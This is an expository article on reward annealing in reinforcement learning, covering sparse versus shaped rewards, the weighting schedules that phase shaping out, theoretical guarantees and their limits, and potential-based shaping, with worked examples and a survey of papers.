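# Annealing from Dense Shaped Rewards to the True Sparse Reward

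## Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and removing the shaping during training

Reward annealing is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error. Early in training, the designer rewards the program for partial progress as well as for success. The designer then lowers the weight of the progress rewards over the course of training, usually to zero, so that by the end only success counts. The name comes from metallurgy, where annealing means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly.

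### The learning problem

The learner, or agent, acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects) and takes an action. The rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, is its policy. After each action the environment supplies a new state and a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, with later rewards counting for less:

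G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is slightly better. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Policy-gradient methods, a common choice for simulated robots, represent the policy as a neural network. They run some episodes and then adjust the network, making an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less. The expected reward usually comes from a critic, a second learned function that estimates future reward from each state.

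Many tasks have a natural reward that is almost always 0. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, define a sparse reward in the usual way, as +1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is easy to specify correctly, since a designer who can recognize success can write it down without knowing how to achieve it. For the same reason, it is often the true reward, the one that expresses what the designer wants. However, the agent can't learn from it until it has succeeded at least once.

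Suppose a sparse-reward task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time and only one of them right. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so it has only about a 9% chance of succeeding even once in 100,000 episodes. In runs without a success, every return is zero, so a policy-gradient method has no good episodes to distinguish from bad ones.

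More computing power helps little here. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, needed 180 years of game experience for each day of training, a figure that *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites to show how much data such learners use. But in the ten-choice task, each further choice multiplies the expected wait by four, so a thousandfold increase in experience allows only five more choices.

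If each correct choice also earns a small reward, one episode in four earns something at the first choice, and an agent that learns to repeat what worked can move on to the second. With perfect memory, it needs about four tries per choice, or some 40 episodes instead of a million. Both figures are idealized, since real learners are slower and real tasks usually have more than one winning sequence. Designers reward partial progress because of the gap between these figures.

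How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on how often the model already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training video-generating models to solve puzzles with a reward only for full success. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The reward was equally sparse for both puzzles, but only the maze solver succeeded often enough to learn from it.

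Physical tasks tend to resemble the harder puzzle. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in games that included a penalty shootout. A kicker that cannot yet walk and moves its joints at random has to reach the ball, kick it hard enough and get it past a defender before it receives any positive reward. Bansal and colleagues describe the probability of winning by random actions as "minuscule" in most of their games.

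### Shaped rewards and what can go wrong with them

A shaped reward, also called a dense or auxiliary reward, is an extra reward for partial progress, given at many steps to guide learning. Bansal and colleagues based theirs on factors such as distance to the goal, forward speed and staying upright. The designer chooses these terms by guessing how a successful agent would behave, and the guess can be wrong.

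In the standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. According to their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned reward while approaching the goal and was not penalized while moving away.

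A behavior like this, which earns much shaped reward but fails at the true task, is an exploit. Circling was a good policy under the reward the agent in the bicycle experiment received, so the agent had not malfunctioned.

Klassen illustrates the trap with a small example. The final step into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each earlier step in the right direction, so a step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth therefore gains 1 every two steps, and without discounting its total eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. With discounting, the better choice can depend on γ. For an agent that starts three steps before the final one, moving back and forth forever is worth about 51 at γ = 0.99, while the direct route is worth about 103. At γ = 0.999, moving back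 and forth is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106. A designer would have trouble telling from the bonus alone whether it will keep the agent from the goal.

Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, because it changes how policies rank. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worry more about this than about failures that are easy to spot, such as the circling bicycles. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaped rewards. One of the 13 penalized changing lanes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaped reward from the true one. This matters for annealing because a designer who has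 blended the two into a single formula cannot remove the shaping later.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known bugs of this kind to shaped rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward is the difference between the scores of successive states, and adding it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With annealing, the designer instead accepts a shaped reward that may favor the wrong behavior, uses it while the agent still needs help, and then removes it. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) explains that it anneals its dense reward because the reward is not potential-based and so alters the optimal policy. Phasing it out brings the learner back to the original task.

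### Two ways to write the annealed reward

Write R for the true reward and F for the shaped reward. The additive form keeps the true reward at full strength and multiplies the shaped reward by a shaping weight λ:

r = R + λF

Annealing means lowering λ, the weight on the dense reward, during training, and the decay schedule sets its value at each point. *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on long manipulation tasks by adding a weighted progress reward to a sparse task reward. *From Connectivity to Rewards* also scales its dense reward by λ, which stays at 0 until the model that produces the dense reward has become reliable, rises to 1, holds there, and then falls linearly to 0.

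The mixture form uses a single number α to trade one reward against the other:

r = αF + (1 − α)R

Bansal and colleagues used this form, decreasing α linearly to zero and giving R only at the last step of a match. *CompetEvo* (2024), a later paper on competing robots whose bodies evolve, also balances dense against sparse rewards with a factor that declines to zero.

At any fixed moment the two forms rank policies in the same order, provided that λ = α/(1 − α). To see why, let J_R and J_F stand for a policy's expected return under each reward alone. Under the mixture the policy scores

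αJ_F + (1 − α)J_R = (1 − α) × [J_R + (α/(1 − α)) × J_F].

The bracketed term is the policy's score under the additive form. The factor 1 − α is positive whenever α is below 1 and is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which of two policies scores higher. Multiplying by it is a positive linear transformation of the reward, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* lists among the changes that preserve the optimal policy. Solving for α in terms of λ gives α = λ/(1 + λ).

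In an invented example, circling earns a shaped return of 5 and a true return of 0, while finishing the task earns a shaped return of 2 and a true return of 1. In the additive form, circling scores 5λ and finishing scores 2λ + 1, so finishing is better once λ drops below 1/3. In the mixture, circling scores 5α and finishing scores 1 + α, so finishing is better once α drops below 1/4. The two thresholds are equivalent because at α = 1/4 the ratio of shaped to true reward weights is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Finishing scores higher well before the weight reaches zero, but an agent that circles in every episode by then has no finished episodes to compare with its circling.

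The forms still differ in practice because λ does not fall linearly when α does, so two papers that both report "linear annealing" can use quite different schedules. If α falls linearly from 1 to 0, λ is 9 a tenth of the way through the schedule, 1 at the halfway point and 0.11 at nine tenths. Most of the shaped reward's relative influence therefore disappears early. At the very start, when α = 1, the true reward has no weight and no finite λ matches the mixture. By contrast, the λ in *From Connectivity to Rewards* never exceeds 1, which corresponds to an α of at most one half.

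The size of the reward changes too. At α = 0.9 the mixture is one tenth as large as the equivalent additive reward, and so are the policy updates, unless the algorithm rescales them. Any fixed-size term in the training objective, such as a bonus for random behavior, then has ten times the relative weight. The critic also has to adjust to the changing reward scale.

A shaping weight λ doesn't mean much unless we know the scale of the rewards it multiplies. Bansal and colleagues gave a reward of 1,000 for a win. With that win reward, shaped rewards weighted by λ = 1 might make up a small part of the return or most of it, depending on how much shaped reward an agent can collect in one match.

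### Other things that designers change during training

Several other techniques start with help and later remove it, and the terminology does not distinguish them. Bansal and colleagues call their annealed reward an exploration "curriculum". *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses the same word for a reward that moves from dense to sparse while a language model learns to plan trips. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses "curriculum learning" to mean ordering tasks by gradually increasing complexity.

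One can distinguish annealing the shaping weight from making the task harder by imagining a frozen policy run before and after the change. If only the shaping weight has changed, the agent does the same things with the same results, and only its score differs. If the task is harder, the same policy runs in a different environment. Bansal and colleagues also changed the environment, separately from their annealing, by varying the opponents while keeping the reward for winning the same. They drew opponents at random from older versions because training against the newest version let one side get so far ahead that the other could not recover.

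Designers also anneal exploration noise. In a simple method, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and its best-known action otherwise. Murphy notes that an agent with a constant ε keeps wasting effort on bad actions, and that annealing ε to zero fixes this. Annealing ε changes how the agent acts without changing the reward for any given action. An agent with too little noise may never find success, but noise alone does not create a reward for riding in circles.

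A designer can also help the agent's body directly, for instance with a simulated force that holds a walking robot upright and weakens over time. This kind of help has also been called shaping, as in the title of a later paper by Randløv (2000), *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. An agent trained this way may come to rely on the support, which is a different risk from learning to collect a reward that the designer never cared about.

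These methods are often combined, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one of them. Zhang and colleagues' system can add a weighted progress reward, but it also practices full tasks more often when they contain a poorly mastered subtask and encourages more random behavior on those subtasks. A higher success rate for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the progress reward itself helps.

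When the shaping weight reaches zero, the policy network at first has the same parameters, the critic's estimates still reflect the old reward, and the agent keeps visiting the states its old behavior leads to. It is therefore uncertain in any given case which effects of the shaped reward will last. Persistence is the survival of a behavior, or of its effects on the learner, after the reward that taught it has been removed. Designers rely on persistence because a kicker that lost the ability to walk when the walking reward ended would have to learn it again. They also have reason to worry that unwanted habits, such as riding in circles, might persist.

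The other open question is how to choose the decay schedule. If the shaped reward fades too early, the agent is left with a sparse reward it cannot yet reach. If it stays too long, the agent trains longer on a reward that may favor an exploit and has less time to learn from the true one.

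## What removing the shaping guarantees, and what it does not

The usual argument for annealing assumes that the agent's reward is the true reward by the end of training, and that the agent learns to do as well as possible under that final reward. If both are true, it doesn't matter what the shaped reward taught the agent early on, because any distortion will be gone when training ends.

*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for simulated combat drones. *LaGEA* (2025) trains robots with feedback from a model that interprets images and text, and likewise has this feedback "gradually relinquish control as the policy becomes competent".

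The argument is valid. A designer can make its premise about the reward true by setting λ to zero, but its premise about the learner is an assumption that can fail even in very simple tasks.

### When the final reward is the true reward

In the additive form r = R + λF, setting λ to zero leaves r = R, regardless of the task or what the agent has learned so far. A fixed schedule is enough to bring λ to zero. In *CompetEvo*, the weight on the dense reward is max((T − t)/T, 0), where t is the training generation and the designer picks T in advance. From generation T onward, the competing robots receive only the sparse reward.

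Some methods may never reduce the shaping to zero. *EaDex* (2026) trains robot hands partly by rewarding them for imitating human demonstrations. As the hands get better at making contact with objects, it lowers the weights on the imitation rewards, but only to fixed lower bounds, and it keeps a separate reward for contact. The final reward therefore still contains terms that were added to help the hands learn. *LaGEA* lowers its shaping weight as the agent improves, so whether the shaping is removed depends on how well the agent learns. An agent that never improved would keep its shaped reward.

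*Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) added a bonus for predictive information, a measure of how much an agent's current sensor readings reveal about its next ones. The paper recommended decaying the bonus's weight, because experiments with a constant weight showed a disadvantage in the long run. The argument for keeping the weight constant was that fading it out would contradict the idea of an agent that keeps learning from its own motivation.

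### A choice between a loop and a goal

Suppose an agent can walk to a goal, where it receives a true reward of 1 after ten discounted steps. Or it can stay at the start and go around a loop forever, earning a shaped reward of 0.1 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

The loop has a true return of 0 and a shaped return of

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10,

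which adds 10λ to the agent's score. Looping is therefore the better choice whenever 10λ exceeds 0.904, or λ exceeds about 0.09.

A policy that loops k times and then walks to the goal scores 10λ(1 − 0.99ᵏ) + 0.904 × 0.99ᵏ. This is a weighted average of the scores for looping forever and for leaving at once, so it can never beat both. The best policy never reaches the goal at λ = 0.10 but goes straight there at λ = 0.09, so its true return jumps from 0 to 0.904 even though λ changes smoothly.

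The threshold is low because the agent can collect the shaped reward over and over. One trip around the loop pays only a tenth as much as the goal, but the total shaped return is about 11 times the true one. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) notes that a reward on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the total even at a small weight. The threshold also depends on γ. It equals γ¹⁰(1 − γ)/0.1, which is about 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

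Thresholds like this are normal when an agent optimizes a weighted sum of rewards. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives the example of a guinea pig that can run to one of four stashes of food. The first contains 1 unit of hay, the second 1 unit of carrot, the third an even mix with 0.6 of each, and the fourth 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot. Suppose hay is the true reward and carrot the shaped one. As the weight on carrot falls, the best choice switches from the carrot to the even mix at 60%, and from the even mix to the hay at 40%. The true return jumps from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1. No weighting makes the fourth stash the best choice, even though it contains more hay than the even mix.

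Plotting each policy's score, J_R + λJ_F, against λ shows why the jumps occur. Each policy gives a straight line whose height at λ = 0 is its true return and whose slope is its shaped return. The best policy at a given λ has the highest line there, and it changes where another line crosses above that one.

The best achievable return does not jump at a crossing. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, proved that if rewards change by at most some amount per step, the best achievable return changes by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. In the loop example, the best return is the larger of 0.904 and 10λ, which are equal at the threshold. A designer who watched only a perfect learner's total reward would see nothing unusual when it abandoned the loop.

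### What holds for an agent that always finds the best policy

If the agent finds an optimal policy at every value of λ, lowering λ can never reduce its true return.

To prove this, take two weights λ₁ < λ₂, neither of them negative, and let π₁ and π₂ be policies that are optimal at those weights. Because π₁ is optimal at λ₁,

J_R(π₁) + λ₁J_F(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) + λ₁J_F(π₂).

Because π₂ is optimal at λ₂,

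J_R(π₂) + λ₂J_F(π₂) ≥ J_R(π₁) + λ₂J_F(π₁).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the true returns and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) × (J_F(π₂) − J_F(π₁)) ≥ 0.

So π₂, the policy for the larger weight, earns at least as much shaped reward as π₁. Rearranging the inequality for λ₁ gives

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≥ λ₁ × (J_F(π₂) − J_F(π₁)) ≥ 0,

which means that π₁ has at least as high a true return as π₂.

Lowering the weight λ may not help at first either. In the loop example, looping is still optimal after the designer reduces λ from 1 to 0.1.

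A second result limits how much true return the shaping can cost. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward alone and π_λ an optimal policy at weight λ. Since π_λ scores at least as well as π* at that weight,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π_λ) ≤ λ × (J_F(π_λ) − J_F(π*)).

The difference in brackets is at most the gap between the highest and lowest shaped returns that any policy can get, so the loss is at most λ times that gap.

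In the loop example the range is 10, so at λ = 0.05 the agent can lose at most 0.5, but it loses nothing because the goal is still the better choice. At the threshold, the limit is 0.904, and an agent that loops loses exactly that much, so no tighter limit of this form could hold for every task.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, call a training objective ε-coherent if the policy that maximizes it comes within ε of the best true return. By this definition, the shaped objective is ε-coherent with ε equal to λ times the range. They studied bonuses for visiting varied states and for acting randomly, which depend on the policy itself. The limit applies to those bonuses too, because the proof only requires each policy to have some shaped return.

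The limit is also useful when the weight stops above zero. If a task has finitely many states and actions, there is always some positive weight below which a perfect learner loses no true return. Let Δ be the gap between the best and next best true returns among policies that always take the same action in the same state. Any λ below Δ divided by the range is small enough. In the loop example this gives 0.904/10, the same threshold as before. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a related result for its own dense reward, which has the same optimal policies as the sparse reward for suitable values of one parameter. But a designer rarely knows Δ before solving the task, so setting λ to zero is safer.

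If the agent's policy falls short of the best score at weight λ by e, the same proof shows that the loss is at most λ times the range, plus e. At λ = 0, this bound is e. An agent that still loops at that point has e = 0.904, and the reward is not the reason it fails.

### Whether the learner optimizes the final reward

The premise about learning has been proved for one idealized learner, Q-learning with a table. The table holds an estimate of future reward for every action in every state, and the agent updates an entry each time it tries that action in that state. Csáji and Monostori showed that if the rewards change during learning but eventually stay within δ of some fixed reward, the table ends up within 4δ/(1 − γ)² of the optimal values for that fixed reward. When λ goes to zero, so does δ, and the table converges to the optimal values for the true reward, whatever the table contained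 before. The agent can have an optimal policy before its estimates are exact, because a table close enough to the optimal values already gives one.

For this learner, early distortions vanish. However, the proof requires the step sizes for each entry to sum to infinity, so the agent must keep trying every action in every state forever. It also covers only the limit and doesn't bound how long the distortions take to vanish. If λ stops at a small positive value, the guarantee can become too loose to be useful. In the loop example with a final weight of 0.01, δ is 0.001 and the formula allows an error of 40, although no true return in that task exceeds 1. A direct comparison with the loop shows that the goal is still the best choice at that weight.

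A more recent theorem, from *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), gives bounds that hold with high probability after a finite time. It covers Q-learning in an environment that changes over time but gets closer to its final form. But the theorem assumes that an agent following any fixed policy will keep visiting every state. The loop example violates this assumption, because an agent that always loops never visits the states on the path to the goal.

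These theorems don't cover most of the robots and game agents trained with annealed rewards, which use neural networks, often with policy-gradient methods. *PC-PG* (2020) notes that when rewards are sparse and the agent's experience doesn't cover enough of the states, the policy gradient often vanishes. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) measured how the true reward changes as a policy's parameters vary. The reward landscape looked fairly smooth with a very large number of samples, but jagged with the number typically used in training. A learner can therefore have trouble finding a change that increases the true reward, even when one exists.

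Once λ is zero, an agent that always loops has no successes to learn from. Real agents usually act with some randomness, which partly determines how long they stay in the loop.

### Following a solution from an easy problem to a hard one

Annealing resembles the optimization techniques called continuation or homotopy methods. *Homotopy Methods*, in the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, describes them as starting from an easy problem with a known solution and following a path to the hard problem. *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation* (Bolland, Louppe and Ernst, 2023) gives the general procedure. The designer deforms the function to be optimized, finds a local optimum, reduces the deformation a little, and searches again from that optimum, repeating until no deformation remains.

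The method finds the best solution if the starting problem is easy and the path of local optima leads to the best solution of the original problem. But Bolland, Louppe and Ernst warn that this is rarely guaranteed, and that choosing the right sequence of problems generally relies on heuristics.

Zhu and colleagues explicitly treat annealing as a continuation method. They lower the weight on the extra reward from 1 to 0 in 100 equal steps. At each step, they copy over the current policy and train it until the trend in its gradient is nearly flat. They also prove that a path connects the solution under the full extra reward to the solution under the true reward.

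The proof assumes that a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank at every solution. Zhu and colleagues adopt this as a standard assumption and do not check it for their task. The proof also defines solutions as points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test that the best policy passes but that policies that are only locally optimal can pass too. So even if the path exists and the agent follows it perfectly, the agent may end at a poor policy.

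The loop example shows how this can happen. The policy has one adjustable number, p, the probability that the agent moves forward at each of the ten steps to the goal. When the agent doesn't move forward, it returns to the start without a reward, or goes around the loop if it is already there. At p = 0 it always loops, and at p = 1 it walks straight to the goal. The table gives the policy's expected score at three weights.

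| p | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.41 | 0.000000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At λ = 0.2, looping is the best policy. At λ = 0.05, the best policy is to walk to the goal, but a looping agent's return would have to fall before it could rise. If the agent moves forward only occasionally, it gives up shaped reward and almost never completes ten forward steps in a row. A method that makes small improvements will therefore keep it in the loop. At λ = 0, moving forward occasionally no longer lowers the agent's return, but it adds almost nothing to it.

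Looping is a local optimum at every positive shaping weight, and it still satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions at zero. The path from the early solution is continuous, but it ends at a true return of 0 because it doesn't follow the best policy when that jumps to the other end of the table. Lowering the weight more slowly doesn't fix this. Bolland, Louppe and Ernst point out that if the deformation shrinks slowly enough, even a single gradient step per change can track the local optimum accurately, but here tracking it accurately keeps the agent looping. *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) notes more generally that homotopy methods can be very sensitive to the schedule and may end at a suboptimal solution.

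Starting with a weight so large that there are no competing local optima does not help either. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst found a trade-off between removing the competing optima and keeping the remaining one close to the best true return. In their simulation, a car has to cross a hill to reach the lower of two valleys. Under the true reward, the best optimum had a return of 71.8 and a false one had 62.2. Large enough exploration bonuses left a single optimum, but tended to move it away from the best policy. With a bonus for visiting varied positions, some intermediate weight left only one optimum, within 1 of the best return. For harder tasks, they suggest changing the weights over time. In the loop example, however, a large weight such as λ = 10 leaves the loop as the only optimum.

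A jump in the best policy does less damage if the agent has already learned the skills the new policy needs. Suppose the agent in the loop could already reach the goal every time it left the start. Once λ fell below 0.09, its score would rise steadily with its probability of leaving, and ordinary small improvements would get it out of the loop. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether the shaped reward teaches skills that the true task also requires.

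The extra reward in Zhu and colleagues' experiments probably did teach such skills, since it penalized bad angles and distances relative to the opponent. They trained one drone on the sparse reward alone, one with the extra reward at full strength throughout, and one with annealing, all against an opponent in level flight. From a disadvantageous starting position, the annealed drone won 98.4% of its fights, the sparse-reward drone 6.6%, and the drone with the permanent extra reward none. From a head-on start, the figures were 99.9%, 73.3% and 7.4%. All three always won from an advantageous position, where the drone with the permanent extra reward was slightly faster than the annealed one.

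These results are better evidence for annealing than the accompanying theorem. The extra reward was very useful when it was annealed away, even though it ruined the final policy when it was kept. But the results come from a single shaped reward that guided the agent roughly toward the goal, and they don't show what would have happened with one that, like the loop, rewarded the agent for staying away from it.

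When following a path fails, one alternative is to search more widely at each step. In *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005) try to find a minimum at each value of the parameter instead of following a continuous path. One version of their method keeps a group of candidate solutions, made by randomly perturbing earlier ones. In annealing, this would mean training several altered copies of the agent each time λ falls. The alterations would have to be large, though. In the loop example at λ = 0.05, a copy would have to move forward about half the time before small improvements took it toward the goal instead of back to the loop.

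## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping rewards never change which policies are best, so with these rewards annealing has no distortion to remove.

### Why a loop earns nothing

The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, such as a higher number nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaped reward

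F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. The agent earns reward by moving to a higher potential and loses it by moving back down.

Over an episode that starts in s₀ and never ends, the shaped return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy has the same shaped return. The earlier limit on how much return a perfect learner can lose to shaping, λ times the range of shaped returns, is therefore zero.

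If the 0.1 per step in the earlier choice between a loop and a goal came from a potential of −10 at the start, walking to the goal would earn the same shaped total of 10. Klassen applies the same fix to the example that gives a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the path and no discounting, a step forward still earns the bonus, but a step back now receives −3 in addition to the usual −1. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it would without shaping.

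The same cancellation works from any later state s. It lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The shift is the same for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is nearly optimal without it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy the best one in some task. A designer who uses another form therefore has to know more about the task.

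The theorem holds for any potential, even one that doesn't help the agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating V*(s), the best expected return available from each state. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has an expected reward of zero after shaping and every other action has less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Finding V* exactly amounts to solving the task, but it can be estimated. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1, they estimated it as −(distance to the goal)/0.8. They reported that potentials like this one could substantially reduce learning time.

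### Where the episode ends

Most training episodes stop after some number of steps N. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that shaping then adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The final state s_N depends on the agent's actions, so the extra term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best.

In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. It therefore prefers the first state, which has no true reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as almost all discount factors used in practice do.

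The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, including a state where a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. If a robot's potential has risen from 0 to 9 when time runs out, the robot receives a shaping reward of −9 on its last step. Without this correction, it earns a reward for stopping near the goal, and shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

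### A starting guess that learning overwrites

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn a table of action values Q(s, a). The first receives potential-based shaping. The second receives no shaping, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After an action with true reward r, the first agent corrects its entry by a fraction of

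r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second agent's correction contains the same two potentials, because they are already in its table entries. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore change by identical amounts and always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, even if some actions are random.

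*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the two methods have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", namely that both agents see the same sequence of samples. When the agents store their values in a table, this condition is less strict than it sounds, because two agents that choose actions with the same probabilities will, on average, generate the same experience.

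When values are stored in a table, potential-based shaping acts as a starting guess that learning gradually overwrites. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry keeps 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its own starting value after 50 updates, though it also picks up some of the guesses in neighboring entries. The agent keeps receiving the shaped reward, but the shaping's influence on behavior fades without a decay schedule.

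The equivalence also limits how much the shaping can help. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once. Even a perfect potential can fail to guide the agent. Müller and Kudenko examined Φ = V* on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the table starts at zero, a correct action still has a value of zero after the agent tries it, so the agent can't tell it from an untried one. Starting the table slightly below zero fixes this, because trying a correct action then raises its value above the rest.

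When Q-learning uses a neural network, the shaped agent behaves like an unshaped one with a fixed term Φ(s) added to the network's output, so the network has to learn Q − Φ instead of Q. If it fits Q − Φ less accurately than Q, the remaining errors can differ between actions and change the agent's choices. The network can also fit Q − Φ more accurately. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help agents with a restricted representation of the state, but left the analysis to future work.

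Recent experiments give little reason to rely on the theorem alone. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to train a broker in a simulated trading game with a known solution, and took the potential from that solution's value function. Across five pairs of runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in three of the five pairs. It also made the reward at each step about 75% more variable. Even a nearly ideal potential did not produce a reliable gain, though five pairs are too few to rule out a useful one.

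*RECREG* (2026) reported worse results in a grid world where the agent also had to satisfy safety rules. With an automatically generated potential, one learner became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy. Another collapsed to the safest policy available, which earned no reward. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but not that a particular learner will find it.

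### Potentials and weights that change during training

The proof so far assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change while the agent learns. The shaped reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached each state. The sum still cancels as long as the agent gives up exactly the potential it was credited with on arrival.

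Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never converged. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, each state it entered received a random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

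No choice of initial values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because initial values are set before the changes occur. A changing potential can keep influencing exploration throughout training, and with more than one learner this can permanently affect the outcome. In a second experiment, two agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which earned 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the pairs learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. They did so more often with random potentials, which contained no useful information. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The shaping changed how often the agents reached each equilibrium without creating any new ones.

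Annealing a potential-based reward is one way of changing the potential, and its timing matters. Suppose the designer multiplies F by a weight λₜ that falls at every step. The agent receives

λₜ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = [γλₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − λₜΦ(s)] + γ(λₜ − λₜ₊₁)Φ(s′).

The first bracket on the right is proper shaping with the changing potential λₜΦ. The last term does not cancel, so while the weight is falling, it acts as an ordinary reward for being in states with a high potential.

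The leftover is usually small. If λ falls from 1 to 0 over a million steps, it drops by 0.001 during a 1,000-step episode. With potentials between 0 and 100, the leftover adds at most 0.1 to the return, compared with a success reward of 1. But for an agent that has not yet succeeded, the leftover is the only part of the return that depends on its policy.

A designer can avoid the leftover by changing the weight only between episodes. Within each episode, λF is then potential-based shaping with the fixed potential λΦ. Alternatively, the designer can put the weight inside the potential, which makes the shaping reward γλₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − λₜΦ(s).

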